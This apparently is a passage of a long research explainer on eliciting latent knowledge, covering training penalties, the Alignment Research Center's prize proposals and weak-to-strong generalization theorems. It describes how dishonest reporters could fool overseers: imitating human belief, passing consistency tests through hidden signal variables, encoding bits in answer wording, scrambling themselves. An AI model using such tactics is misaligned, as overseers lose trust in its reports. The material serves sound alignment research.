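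An expert still has to label results that have no formal proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published that February about an earlier set of research-level problems, acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the October results to be right or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and his concern is with the results that Lean has not checked. The share of results with formal proofs can be much lower in a particular field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only one with a formal proof. Quartz (2026)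 reports that OpenAI had formalized every step of all ten results in a smaller release, announced in August.

A successful check shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal version matches the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, an overseer who used the Lean check to label the written argument would have attached the label to the wrong proof.

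Proof checkers provide no label when a model fails to find a proof, since a statement may be true even if nobody has proved it. A model might expect, with good reason, that a conjecture is true, as mathematicians often do, but the checker couldn't confirm it. Overseers could train the model on statements that proofs have since settled and hope that it reports as honestly on open ones, but they would again be relying on transfer.

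Most questions about the physical world cannot be fully formalized. Engineers might prove that the camera's software always passes on the image it receives, assuming the chip works as specified. The attack through the transistors would make that assumption false without affecting the proof.

### An overseer's place in the definition

Suppose that overseer O₂ can produce every training set that O₁ can, and some others:

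𝓛(O₁, b₁) ⊆ 𝓛(O₂, b₂)

If one of O₁'s training sets produces an honest reporter, O₂ can use the same set and ignore its additional labels. Any knowledge accessible to O₁ is therefore accessible to O₂, given the same training procedure and standard of success. The reverse need not hold. For example, an owner who employs skilled operators may be able to train a reporter to reveal an attack on weakness number 9, even if an owner who employs only observers cannot.

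This relation doesn't imply that a long enough series of better overseers will make everything the predictor knows accessible. In each of Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples, the dishonest reporter uses whatever the labelers have come to understand, and it can fit their labels because they can't label what they don't understand. To rule out every such reporter through labels alone, the labelers would have to understand everything the predictor knows that is relevant to the questions. They could then answer the hard questions themselves and would need the reporter only to save time.

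Even so, better labels may make training less likely to produce a dishonest reporter. A reporter that simulates a person watching a video is fairly simple, but one that must also account for skilled operators, assistants and hidden instruments may be much more complicated, while the translation the honest reporter needs may stay the same. Whether this helps depends on how strongly training favors reporters that are simpler or need less computation. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, besides better data, developers need some inductive bias toward the honest reporter.

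## Which preferences in training would favor the truth

Let F be the set of reporters that fit every label the overseer can produce. An assumption that rescued the criterion would have to guarantee that training selects a member of F that is also honest on the hard questions. Christiano and colleagues look for such a guarantee by adding a penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes

L(m) + λ · C(m)

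L(m) is reporter m's loss on the labels, C(m) is a penalty on how the reporter works, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, all the reporters in F fit them equally well, and training selects the one with the lowest penalty. The direct translator T therefore wins if

C(T) < C(m) for every dishonest reporter m in F.

Beating the human simulator is not enough, because F also contains reporters such as the one that reads the scale under the pedestal.

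Developers might add the penalty themselves, or it might describe a preference already present in training. To add it, they must be able to compute it without knowing the answers to the hard questions, so Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty on a reporter's parameters and computation. Such a penalty would also violate an assumption of Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which is indifference between capable agents.

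### Simplicity

The argument for a simplicity penalty is that a translator should be simpler than a human simulator. A human simulator needs the labelers' whole model of the world, including all its concepts and the relationships among them, and a method for drawing conclusions from it. A translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, because the predictor already represents how things in the world affect one another.

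Restricting the questions each reporter answers could increase this advantage. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. A translator that answers only "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" needs to define only a few concepts. A simulator still needs most of the human model, since people may use anything they know about cameras, robbers or glass to answer it.

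Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends on the human model, which stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator can be fairly short, but moving to molecules, then atoms, then fields would add another set of definitions each time.

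For illustration, suppose that a simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and that a translator needs 200,000 bits for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and the human ones. With k layers, the translator is shorter if

200,000 · k < 1,000,000,

that is, if there are fewer than five layers. With four layers, it is 200,000 bits shorter than the simulator, and with six it is 200,000 bits longer. The lead at four layers could also absorb some labeling mistakes. If predictable mistakes cost the translator 808 bits in every 10,000 labels, as in the earlier example, they would use up the lead after about 2.5 million labels.

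Christiano and colleagues admit that physics doesn't have endless layers, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. They also think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

The simulator may also be much shorter than a whole human model. If the predictor is a language model, it already predicts people, so a reporter only has to find the part that represents what the labeler will say. In 2021, Christiano used illustrative figures of 1,000 bits for finding the human answer and 10,000 for an honest translation. If the simulator in the example above needed only 1,000 bits, it would be shorter than the translator even with a single layer.

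The translator might be able to reuse the same knowledge. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the problem with Christiano, finds it very plausible that a model of the world that includes people already contains most of what a translator needs to know about language. Honesty would then require little extra. But he describes two situations where this fails. If the predictor represents people as collections of neurons, the meanings of their words may be hard to extract. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, it also has to represent their biases, and the simplest way to reuse that reasoning would copy the mistakes along with the meanings.

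### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The number of layers might stay small even for very capable predictors. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, a wide range of learning systems will converge on certain high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. These concepts summarize the information about a thing that is relevant to its surroundings. For example, someone predicting where a diamond will be tomorrow can ignore the motion of its atoms and track one solid object. If a capable predictor does this too, it has a variable for the diamond, and the translator only has to find that variable.

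If the hypothesis is true, k in the example would stay near zero as the predictor grew. Christiano and colleagues think that language models may mostly think in the same concepts as people. They also think that some of the models' thinking may be quite alien, with no short explanation, and that this may become more common as models surpass human abilities. The evidence is mixed. Radford and colleagues found a sentiment unit that corresponds closely to a human concept, while the planetary model that Vafa and colleagues studied predicted orbits without any recognizable concept of force.

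Even if the hypothesis is true, training may not produce an honest reporter, because what a labeler will believe is also a natural concept for a model that has to predict people. The predictor may have one variable for the diamond and another for people's beliefs about it, both easy to find. The hypothesis would remove the simulator's advantage with large predictors, but something else would have to make training favor the diamond variable.

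### Making the honest answer pay for itself

In 2021, Christiano proposed a way to stop a preference for simplicity from favoring imitation. He imagined a network with a model of the world and two output heads, one that answers honestly and one that predicts what a human would say. Both heads should give the same answers on a carefully checked set of questions. He wanted to use that agreement to shorten the description of the people in the world model, which would make up for the bits needed to describe the honest head.

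Under his proposal, training behaves as if it chose the network's parameters in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and part of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage chooses the remaining parameters at random, repeating until the two heads agree on the checked questions. If only one choice in 2^10,000 makes them agree, discarding the others makes each remaining choice 2^10,000 times as probable, which is the same as making it 10,000 bits shorter.

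Suppose also that the whole world model takes a trillion bits, half of them fixed in the first stage. The total is then:

(½ trillion + 10,000 + 1,000) + (½ trillion − 10,000) = 1 trillion + 1,000 bits

A network that only imitates people needs the same total number of bits, because it needs the world model and the 1,000-bit head. Agreement between the heads therefore offsets the bits needed for the honest head. This only removes the penalty on honesty, so Christiano added a step to favor honesty.

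In that step, overseers label some questions with a more elaborate process, using many recordings and AI assistants, and find cases where the ordinary labelers were wrong. Training fits the network's main head to these corrected labels too, so a head that predicts the ordinary labelers no longer fits. A head that predicts the elaborate process does fit, but Christiano supposed that it would take 2,000 bits. Using it for both heads takes a trillion plus 2,000 bits in all, while pairing the honest head with a predictor of the ordinary labelers still takes a trillion plus 1,000. Training therefore favors the honest network by 1,000 bits. Christiano warned that several assumptions behind this result could easily fail.

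One of several problems Hubinger found with the proposal is that a dishonest network can also save bits by imposing a condition on the second stage. For example, it could keep only world models that are logically consistent, or only those that can predict one part of each training input from another. Such a condition may already determine most of what the world model has to contain, including how people use language. Requiring the two heads to agree would then save too few additional bits to offset the bits that honesty requires.

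To stop a network from using the training data in this way, Hubinger tried a version that checks for agreement on all possible inputs. But people don't understand every question, so this version requires agreement only on questions a person should understand. A world model in which people understand nothing then passes every check. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to that version. He also had no satisfactory answer to how training would determine which parts of the world model belong in which stage.

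### Speed

The argument for penalizing computation is that the translator needs less of it than the simulator. The predictor already had to infer where the diamond would be in order to predict the video, so the translator only has to read that result and put it into human terms. The simulator has to start over from the predicted video and work out what a person would conclude, even to answer one simple question.

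However, reading the result can also take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor with 10¹³ variables. A translator that had to take one step per variable would need ten trillion steps per answer. A simulator that could get its answer from the human model in a billion steps would be 10,000 times faster. It would be slower only if the training questions required it to repeat more than ten trillion steps of the predictor's inference.

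A hard question helps the translator only when the predictor has already solved the problem, the overseer knows the solution, and the simulator would have to solve the problem again. If the video shows an encrypted message and the overseer asks what it says, the simulator can't decode it, but neither can the predictor, so the translator has no result to read.

An operator who plans the tampering herself might be able to supply such questions. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that some set of questions would give the translator a large enough advantage. They consider this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones, but they would also have to show that the simulator has no easier way to save time than becoming a translator.

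### Penalizing what a reporter reads

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that depend on late results of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The translator can read the variables that represent the diamond as soon as the predictor has computed them. Developers could base the penalty on all the computation needed to produce the variables the reporter reads. They would also count the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw input and repeating the predictor's work.

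Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order, and a robber takes the diamond after ten minutes. The translator can answer once the predictor reaches minute ten. The simulator has to wait until the predictor finishes the hour, since a clue in minute fifty might still reveal the theft to the people watching.

Suppose the robber disables the camera at minute five and will take the diamond at minute ten only if he can do so unnoticed. At minute five, the predictor's computation doesn't yet settle whether he will take it, but it already implies that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could answer yes as soon as it could show either that the diamond was safe or that people would think so. This reporter would answer five minutes before the translator, and would be wrong if the robber took the diamond. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training questions,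 the penalty will favor it.

Others suggested versions of this idea in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new training strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mostly for ideas it had already considered. A proposal won if it overcame all the counterexamples the center had listed by then, but the center described ways the winning proposals might still fail.

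Several entrants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations a reporter could use. If the reporter chooses which ones to read, the robber who disables the camera is again a counterexample. If developers choose them in advance, they may leave out the ones a translator needs. For example, a predictor might keep a list of sentences about the world and put the sentence about the diamond in a different place each time. Developers could instead give many reporters different random selections and hope that some selections would be enough for a translator but not for a simulator. This fails if simulation needs so few activations that nearly every selection that allows translation also allows simulation.

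Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state to keep what a reporter needs to answer questions but not what it would need to reconstruct the video. But the most compact summary might come from predicting what people would believe and recording only the answers they would give. That would discard everything people don't understand, including the hidden tampering. The center wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a summary efficiently, so this proposal seems to make the simulator's task harder.

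### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A translator interprets the variables of one particular predictor. It might determine whether the diamond is present by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal. If another predictor used those variables for something else, the translator's answers would be nonsense. A human simulator reads only the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers.

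A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and checking whether the predictor it has been given matches. If it matches, the reporter simulates a human, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. It therefore works with exactly one predictor. The stored description has to be long if the predictor is complicated, but some very large predictors have short descriptions. For example, a detailed physical simulation may contain trillions of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

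This counterexample requires a more unusual predictor than the earlier ones did. The predictor must be large enough to make translation long and slow, but regular enough for a short program to describe it. Combining several penalties can therefore narrow the set of cases in which training favors a dishonest reporter, even if each penalty fails alone.

Some entrants wanted to penalize reporters that developers could easily adapt to other predictors, or that contained information useful for predicting people. The Alignment Research Center replied that a human simulator could be scrambled, as a programmer can scramble software so that it still runs but nobody can reuse its parts. If simulation is much shorter than translation, even a scrambled simulator may be shorter than a translator.

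### Consistency across different cases

The reporters could also differ in how their answers to related questions fit together. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but one leaves a visible trace of tampering and the other doesn't. A human simulator reports tampering only in the case with the trace. Overseers who saw both answers might be suspicious that such a small difference changed the reported outcome. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing these patterns across many inputs, which would force a dishonest reporter to take its answers in other cases into account. If it couldn't predict which cases the overseers would compare, it might have to consider an enormous number, and answering honestly might take less computation.

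But a reporter could learn to tell consistent false stories. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such stories always exist, since otherwise checking for consistency would establish the truth. How hard they are to find depends mostly on what people can check, so for a sufficiently complicated predictor, inventing a consistent story might be easier than translating what the predictor knows. They call this argument "far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

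Sam Marks won a prize for requiring a reporter's answers to change gradually when the situation does. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a robber puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. He takes one second to raise it on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt he takes about two milliseconds, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The translator reports a theft on both the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator reports one only on the ninth.

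Developers would have to measure how similar two situations are. Comparing the predictor's activations, the obvious method, fails if the predictor stores sentences, because inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. Physical descriptions can have the same problem. A slightly faster ball may clear an obstacle it would otherwise have hit and end up somewhere quite different.

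Abram Demski's winning proposal would test how the reporter's answers change when developers alter the predictor's state. The developers make the smallest change that gets the reporter to say, for example, that the diamond is missing, then rerun the later part of the computation and check whether the reporter's other answers make sense. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by using one part of the state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter answers by simulating a person watching the video. The smallest change that alters its answer is then a change to the signal, which the reporter can treat as an instruction to answer consistently as if the diamond were missing.

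### Making the answers useful

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, as the direct translator's do. This would penalize a simulator that answered yes for every plan with the same predicted video. But a simulator could use the predictor's state to pick at random among the stories a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without being more accurate.

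A stronger version requires the answers to help another AI do something. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for one such design, which trains the predictor and the reporter together. One part of the network observes the situation and answers questions about it, and another part predicts the video using only those answers. If the answers contain only what people would believe, they leave out information about hidden events that the second part needs to predict accurately. To predict well, the network would have to put its knowledge into answers that people can also understand.

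The two parts might pass information in a hidden code instead. If each answer has 16 equally good wordings, the choice of wording can carry four bits, so 1,000 answers can carry 4,000 bits. The second part could also ask directly what the input was. Krakovna and colleagues suggested limiting the length and variety of the answers and penalizing questions and answers that don't sound human. They acknowledged that these limits might make the system worse at its task, though perhaps not by much if a high-level summary is enough for good predictions.

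Even with limits on its wording, a reporter could encode information in the content of its answers. The overseer may not know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so a reporter could invent events there to represent facts about the vault. Developers can avoid questions so plainly unrelated to the task, but when tampering is possible, the video leaves many details uncertain. The Alignment Research Center considered it a further pessimistic assumption that a reporter could encode information efficiently in these details while keeping its story consistent.

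*ELK Proposal* describes an AI that must do part of its thinking inside a simulated human. An encoder turns the AI's picture of the situation into human beliefs, the simulated human reasons for a while, and a decoder returns the result to the AI. If the encoder passed on only what people would infer from the video, it would waste the human's time, because the AI already has that information. Training also varies when the human takes over and for how long, so the encoder can't easily distinguish when the human will be helping with a prediction from when they will be answering an overseer's question.

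But a report can be useful to a person without being honest. Hubinger suggested an encoder that shows the simulated human what several additional cameras would record if they were in the room. In ordinary cases these pictures are accurate and help the human reason about what will happen. But if the tampering would also fool the imaginary cameras, the human still concludes that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center describes an even less honest possibility, in which the AI tells the human about an imaginary computer whose output matters, so that the human does a calculation the AI needs. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90% probability that every simple version of the design has a counterexample.

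### Gradual training

Another group of entrants would start with a predictor so simple that translation is easier than simulation, then make it slightly more capable at each step and update the reporter to match. If each update to an honest reporter is small, staying honest might always require a smaller change than starting to simulate a person. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason.

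This works only if the predictor's way of representing the world also changes gradually. The center illustrates the problem with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. A predictor could calculate every cell or track gliders as whole objects. One that began with cells might start using gliders in a small share of its calculations. The reporter would then need a new translation for gliders, even though gliders hardly affected the reporter's answers yet. Adding a human simulator for that part might be simpler, and as the predictor came to rely on gliders, more and more of the reporter's answers would come from the simulator.

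Overseers could also train a reporter on increasingly careful human judgments and hope that it would extrapolate from them to the truth. However, it might learn to imitate a judge who is better than any in training but can still be fooled by some tampering. If overseers labeled each judgment with the quality of its judge, training would penalize a reporter that imitated this one judge in every case. The reporter could still learn how judgments of each quality arose in training, and then behave badly when the overseer asked for a quality that had never occurred there.

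*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a version of this idea on a small scale. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It received one point for catching a mistake and s points for wrongly agreeing with the user. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be persuaded, which corresponded to s. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be persuaded at all, a description never used in training.

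The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. But results varied widely across nine training runs that differed only in random seed, and three runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree. The task was also much easier than the one in the vault. Whenever s was below one, the reward favored catching the user's mistake, so training included evaluators for whom the honest answer was best. The model had to extend that behavior to a stricter evaluator, rather than find an answer that no evaluator in training could have checked.

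### What gradient descent prefers

Some of these penalties resemble preferences that networks already have. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) collects evidence that transformers favor simple functions. They tend to learn them before complicated ones and have a stronger preference for simplicity than LSTMs, an older kind of network for text. In some tasks that require a network to handle longer inputs than it saw in training, transformers appear to learn the shortest program that fits the training data, where programs are written in a small language designed to describe transformers.

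A common measure of simplicity in this research is average sensitivity, or how much the output is expected to change when one input token changes. This is narrower than having a short description. A programmer could write one line of code to check whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, but the function is highly sensitive because changing any entry changes the answer, and transformers have difficulty learning it. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) finds that average sensitivity doesn't fully explain how models such as GPT-2 come to rely on only a few of their inputs, and proposes a different measure.

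A preference for low sensitivity could even favor the human simulator. Suppose changing one action in a plan causes the real diamond to be swapped for a perfect copy. The honest answer to whether the real diamond is still there changes from yes to no, while the simulator's answer stays yes. So evidence that training favors simple functions is not yet evidence that it favors translation.

The trade-off between loss on the labels and the reporter's complexity has more direct support. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains which features a network learns by adding the length of the description of its rule to the length of the description of the data given that rule. A network starts with a simple shortcut and moves to a more complex feature only when there is enough data for the better fit to outweigh the added complexity. More data can therefore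 rule out a bad shortcut, but it can also lead the network to learn a complex, unreliable cue, which developers might prevent by using less data.

If the same account holds for reporters, training would favor the simpler of two reporters that fit the labels perfectly, no matter how many more labels of the same kind were added. Only labels that the two reporters fit differently could change this, whether correct labels from a skilled operator or predictable mistakes.

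A preference for simplicity can also keep a network from learning the true rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs got stuck on rules that were too simple. Because training involves randomness, some models came considerably closer to the true rule than others. If honest translation were the more complicated rule, a stronger preference for simplicity would likewise make it harder to learn.

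Developers have some control over how strongly a network prefers simplicity. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for solutions that still work well after small changes to the parameters, gives transformers a weaker preference for simplicity than ordinary gradient descent does. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 claim that networks have a built-in Occam's razor, but it also cites 2025 work that gave networks a preference for complexity by changing their activation functions, the simple operations applied inside each unit. Developers who knew whether a stronger or weaker preference for simplicity favored honesty could try to adjust it accordingly.

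There is less reason to expect training to favor speed automatically. An ordinary transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, so training doesn't reward a reporter for finishing early. The reporter's depth limits how much it can compute for each token, which could exclude a very slow simulator but could equally exclude a slow translator. Developers who wanted a preference for speed would have to build one, for example by letting the reporter answer from an early layer and penalizing it for each additional layer.

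### Testing the assumptions

None of these studies of simplicity compares a translator with a human simulator. Researchers could do so using questions that their chosen labelers often get wrong but whose true answers the researchers know. They would train one copy of the reporter on the true answers and another on the labelers' answers, then compare the copies' excess description length, the measure Donoway and colleagues propose. If the true answers took fewer bits, this would support the assumption that translation is simpler for that predictor and training procedure.

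A result for one predictor may not hold for a larger one. In the crossover example, the honest translator's lead falls from 800,000 bits with one layer to 200,000 with four, so it wins in all four experiments but loses with six layers. Researchers who recorded only which reporter won would have no warning of this, but if they measured the lead, they could see it shrink by 200,000 bits with each layer and predict a tie at five. That forecast would fail if a larger predictor represented the world in an entirely new way, such as by gliders instead of cells.

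Researchers can test the assumption that honest answers are available earlier in the predictor's computation by attaching reporters to different layers and checking whether they can extract the truth at an earlier layer than the labelers' mistaken beliefs. They can test the natural abstraction hypothesis by looking for the same human concepts in networks of different sizes and designs. The search should include both physical facts and people's beliefs about those facts, because a reporter could use either.

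Researchers also need to repeat the training, since the same procedure can produce different reporters. If 300 runs were all honest, the 3/n bound used for test questions would put the failure rate in that setting below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The nine runs in the arithmetic experiment show that failures happen, but they give only a rough idea of how often.

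## When a student corrects the mistakes in its labels

Researchers have proved theorems about when a trained model will be more accurate than its training labels. Most of these theorems concern weak-to-strong training, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman models. A small language model, the teacher, first learns a task from correct labels. It then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and a much larger model, the student, learns from those labels. Burns and colleagues also train a copy of the large model on correct labels to show how well the student could have done.

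The student could copy its teacher, mistakes included, since that would give it the lowest loss. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because pretraining had already given it a good representation of the task, which the labels only had to elicit. In their experiments, students consistently outperformed their teachers.

The criterion for accessible knowledge depends on a similar hope, but Christiano and colleagues would leave hard questions unlabeled, while a weak teacher labels them too and gets many wrong. A student that answers these questions correctly fits the labels less well than one that copies the teacher's answers. If training produces the better student, something other than the labels must be responsible, and the theorems describe what that could be.

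Let f* be the function that gives the true answers, w the teacher, and s the trained student. If the answers are numbers, the distance between two functions f and g is the average squared difference between their answers:

d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

Here the inputs x come from a fixed distribution P. The weak error is d(w, f*), the student error is d(s, f*), and the disagreement is d(s, w). An overseer can measure the disagreement by comparing the student's answers with the labels, but measuring either error requires the true answers.

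### A bound from disagreement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions,

student error ≤ weak error − disagreement.

The result assumes that training uses the squared loss and finds the student function closest to the teacher over the whole distribution P. The student's possible functions must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if developers train only the last linear layer of a network. The target must also be realizable, meaning that one of the student's possible functions gives the true answers.

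If the weak error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student error is at most 0.20. If the student can reproduce every label its teacher would give, the disagreement is zero and the student has the same error as its teacher. The bound is then 0.30, which no longer guarantees improvement.

The proof treats functions as points and d as squared distance. The student is the point in the set closest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in the set. The set is convex, so it contains the line segment from the student to the truth. If the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step along this segment would reach a point closer to the teacher, which is impossible because the student is already the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the Pythagorean theorem gives the bound. If the set contains all linear functions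 of the student's features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the disagreement.

For example, suppose the diamond is safe in every video, so the true answer is always 1. Half the videos are dim. The labeler answers 1 for bright videos but 0.4 for dim ones, which gives a weak error of 0.18. A student that can't represent brightness has to give every video the same answer, and it fits the labels best by answering their average, 0.7. Its error and its disagreement with the labeler are both 0.09. A student that can represent brightness will answer 1 and 0.4, like the labeler, and its error will be 0.18. The first student does better because it can't express the labeler's mistake, not because it detected the mistake.

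Charikar and colleagues suggest that the teachers that disagree most with their students are the best at eliciting what the students know. This assumes the student can express the truth. When the researchers made the better model the teacher instead, the disagreement roughly matched the accuracy the student lost. An overseer who sees only that a reporter disagrees with its labels can't tell whether the reporter is more or less accurate than the labels.

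They also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and learn from a limited number of labels. If the best student function has error ε, the bound grows by a term proportional to √ε. The limited sample adds other terms, which shrink only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of labels. With ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, as large as the gain in the example above. In one of their tests, on a dataset of molecular properties, weak error minus disagreement averaged −0.89 for one teacher, although no error can be negative. The student's actual error was 1.39, so the additional terms were substantial.

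Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. It also weakens the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also adapts the proof to a measure of the difference between probability distributions. With these extensions, the theorem applies to yes-or-no questions, but the student still improves on its teacher only where the two differ.

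### Neighbors that outvote a mistake

A student can also correct a label because it gives similar inputs the same answer. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but a student that works from a pretrained representation of each review's meaning can't copy the rule as easily, and can do better than its teacher.

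Their theory links each input to a set of neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same review. A student is robust at an input if it gives almost all the neighbors the same answer as the input itself. The other condition, expansion, requires groups of inputs with correct labels to have enough neighbors with wrong labels. More exactly, let B be the correctly labeled inputs that share a true answer and A the mislabeled ones. Expansion with constants c and q holds if every relevant subset U of B that makes up more than a fraction q of B satisfies

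P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B),

where N(U) contains all the neighbors of U. The relevant subsets are those on which some possible student is robust and correct.

Suppose there are ten positive reviews in two groups of five. In each group, the teacher mislabels one review, and the other four are paraphrases of it. A fully robust student gives every review in a group the same answer, so if it copies the teacher's mistake, it also gets the four correctly labeled reviews wrong.

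| Student | Labels it contradicts | Wrong answers | Fully robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "positive" throughout | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Answers "negative" for one group | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Answers "negative" for both groups | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Copies every label | 0 | 2 | No |

Among the robust students, the one that fits the labels best makes no mistakes. For a fully robust student that fits the labels well enough, the theorem by Lang and colleagues simplifies to

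student error ≤ disagreement + α · (1 − 1.5c),

where α is the fraction of mislabeled inputs and disagreement is now the fraction of labels that the student contradicts. Here α is 0.2, c can be as close to 1 as we like, and the best student contradicts 0.2 of the labels. The bound is therefore about 0.10, half the teacher's error rate, although the actual error is zero.

If the two mislabeled reviews were instead paraphrases of each other and of nothing else, a robust student could copy both mistakes without contradicting any other label. Expansion would fail, and the student would be no better than its teacher. Lang and colleagues found some evidence of this difference in a test on film reviews. For negative reviews, expansion was high, and the worst of five students was wrong 4% of the time, against 11% for the teacher. For positive reviews, expansion was lower, and the worst student was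 wrong 35% of the time, against 33% for the teacher.

In the SmartVault, the result depends on what counts as a neighbor. If neighbors are videos that look alike, the video of a glass copy is next to videos of the real diamond. A student that gives similar pictures the same answer will say that the diamond is safe, as the human simulator does. If neighbors are sequences of events that the predictor represents similarly, a hidden theft may be next to thefts that people caught, and their correct labels could outweigh the mistake. Sam Marks proposed this kind of robustness when he suggested that a reporter's answers should change gradually. But the theorem allows any definition of neighbors and doesn't determine which one a trained network will follow.

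Some inputs may help a student learn the more useful kind of similarity. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to overlap points, which contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can use. Clumsy tampering might be an example, since people can see a hand in front of the lens and the predictor also represents the blocked camera. A student that learns to use that representation could also recognize tampering when no hand is visible. But the visible hand fits the same labels, so the student may learn to rely on it instead.

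### Mistakes that the student has no feature for

Lang and colleagues explain a student's success by its failure to fit some wrong labels. But large networks can often fit every training label and still do well on new inputs. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) explain both cases by the features each model uses to represent its inputs.

They divide each model's representation into a principal part, whose patterns in a finite sample reflect the whole distribution, and a remainder that behaves much like noise. The remainder can help a model memorize its training labels, but only what it learns through the principal part affects its answers to new questions. Let y be the vector of true answers to n training questions. Let P_w and P_s be matrices that keep the part of y that the teacher and the student, respectively, can express through their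 principal features. The theorem states that the average squared difference between a student trained on the teacher's labels and one trained on true labels is approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n.

The factor I − P_w leaves what the teacher can't express, which is the source of its mistakes. P_s then keeps the mistakes that the student can express, which are the ones it repeats.

In their example, the true answer y and a disturbance ζ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher's only useful feature is √0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ, so its best prediction is about

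0.6y + 0.49ζ.

The teacher's error is therefore 0.4y − 0.49ζ, and its average square is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a clean feature for y and no principal feature for ζ, so it learns 0.6y. Its average squared error on new inputs is 0.16, even though it has memorized the teacher's training labels almost perfectly. Its average squared disagreement with the teacher there is 0.24, which is the gain that Charikar and colleagues' theorem predicts for a student of this kind.

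If the student also has a strong feature for ζ, it can reproduce the teacher's labels in full, so it learns 0.6y + 0.49ζ and its error rises to 0.40. It could still answer perfectly using only its clean feature for the truth, but because it can now also represent what misled the teacher, the whole gain disappears. A human simulator requires a feature like the one for ζ.

Xue and colleagues also derive a label-free measure of the overlap between these spaces, and report that it correlates strongly with students' errors across many language models. The measure requires the teacher's internal activations. Developers have these for a small language model but have nothing comparable for a person, so they couldn't apply the measure directly to human labelers.

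### Later theorems and the limits they rely on

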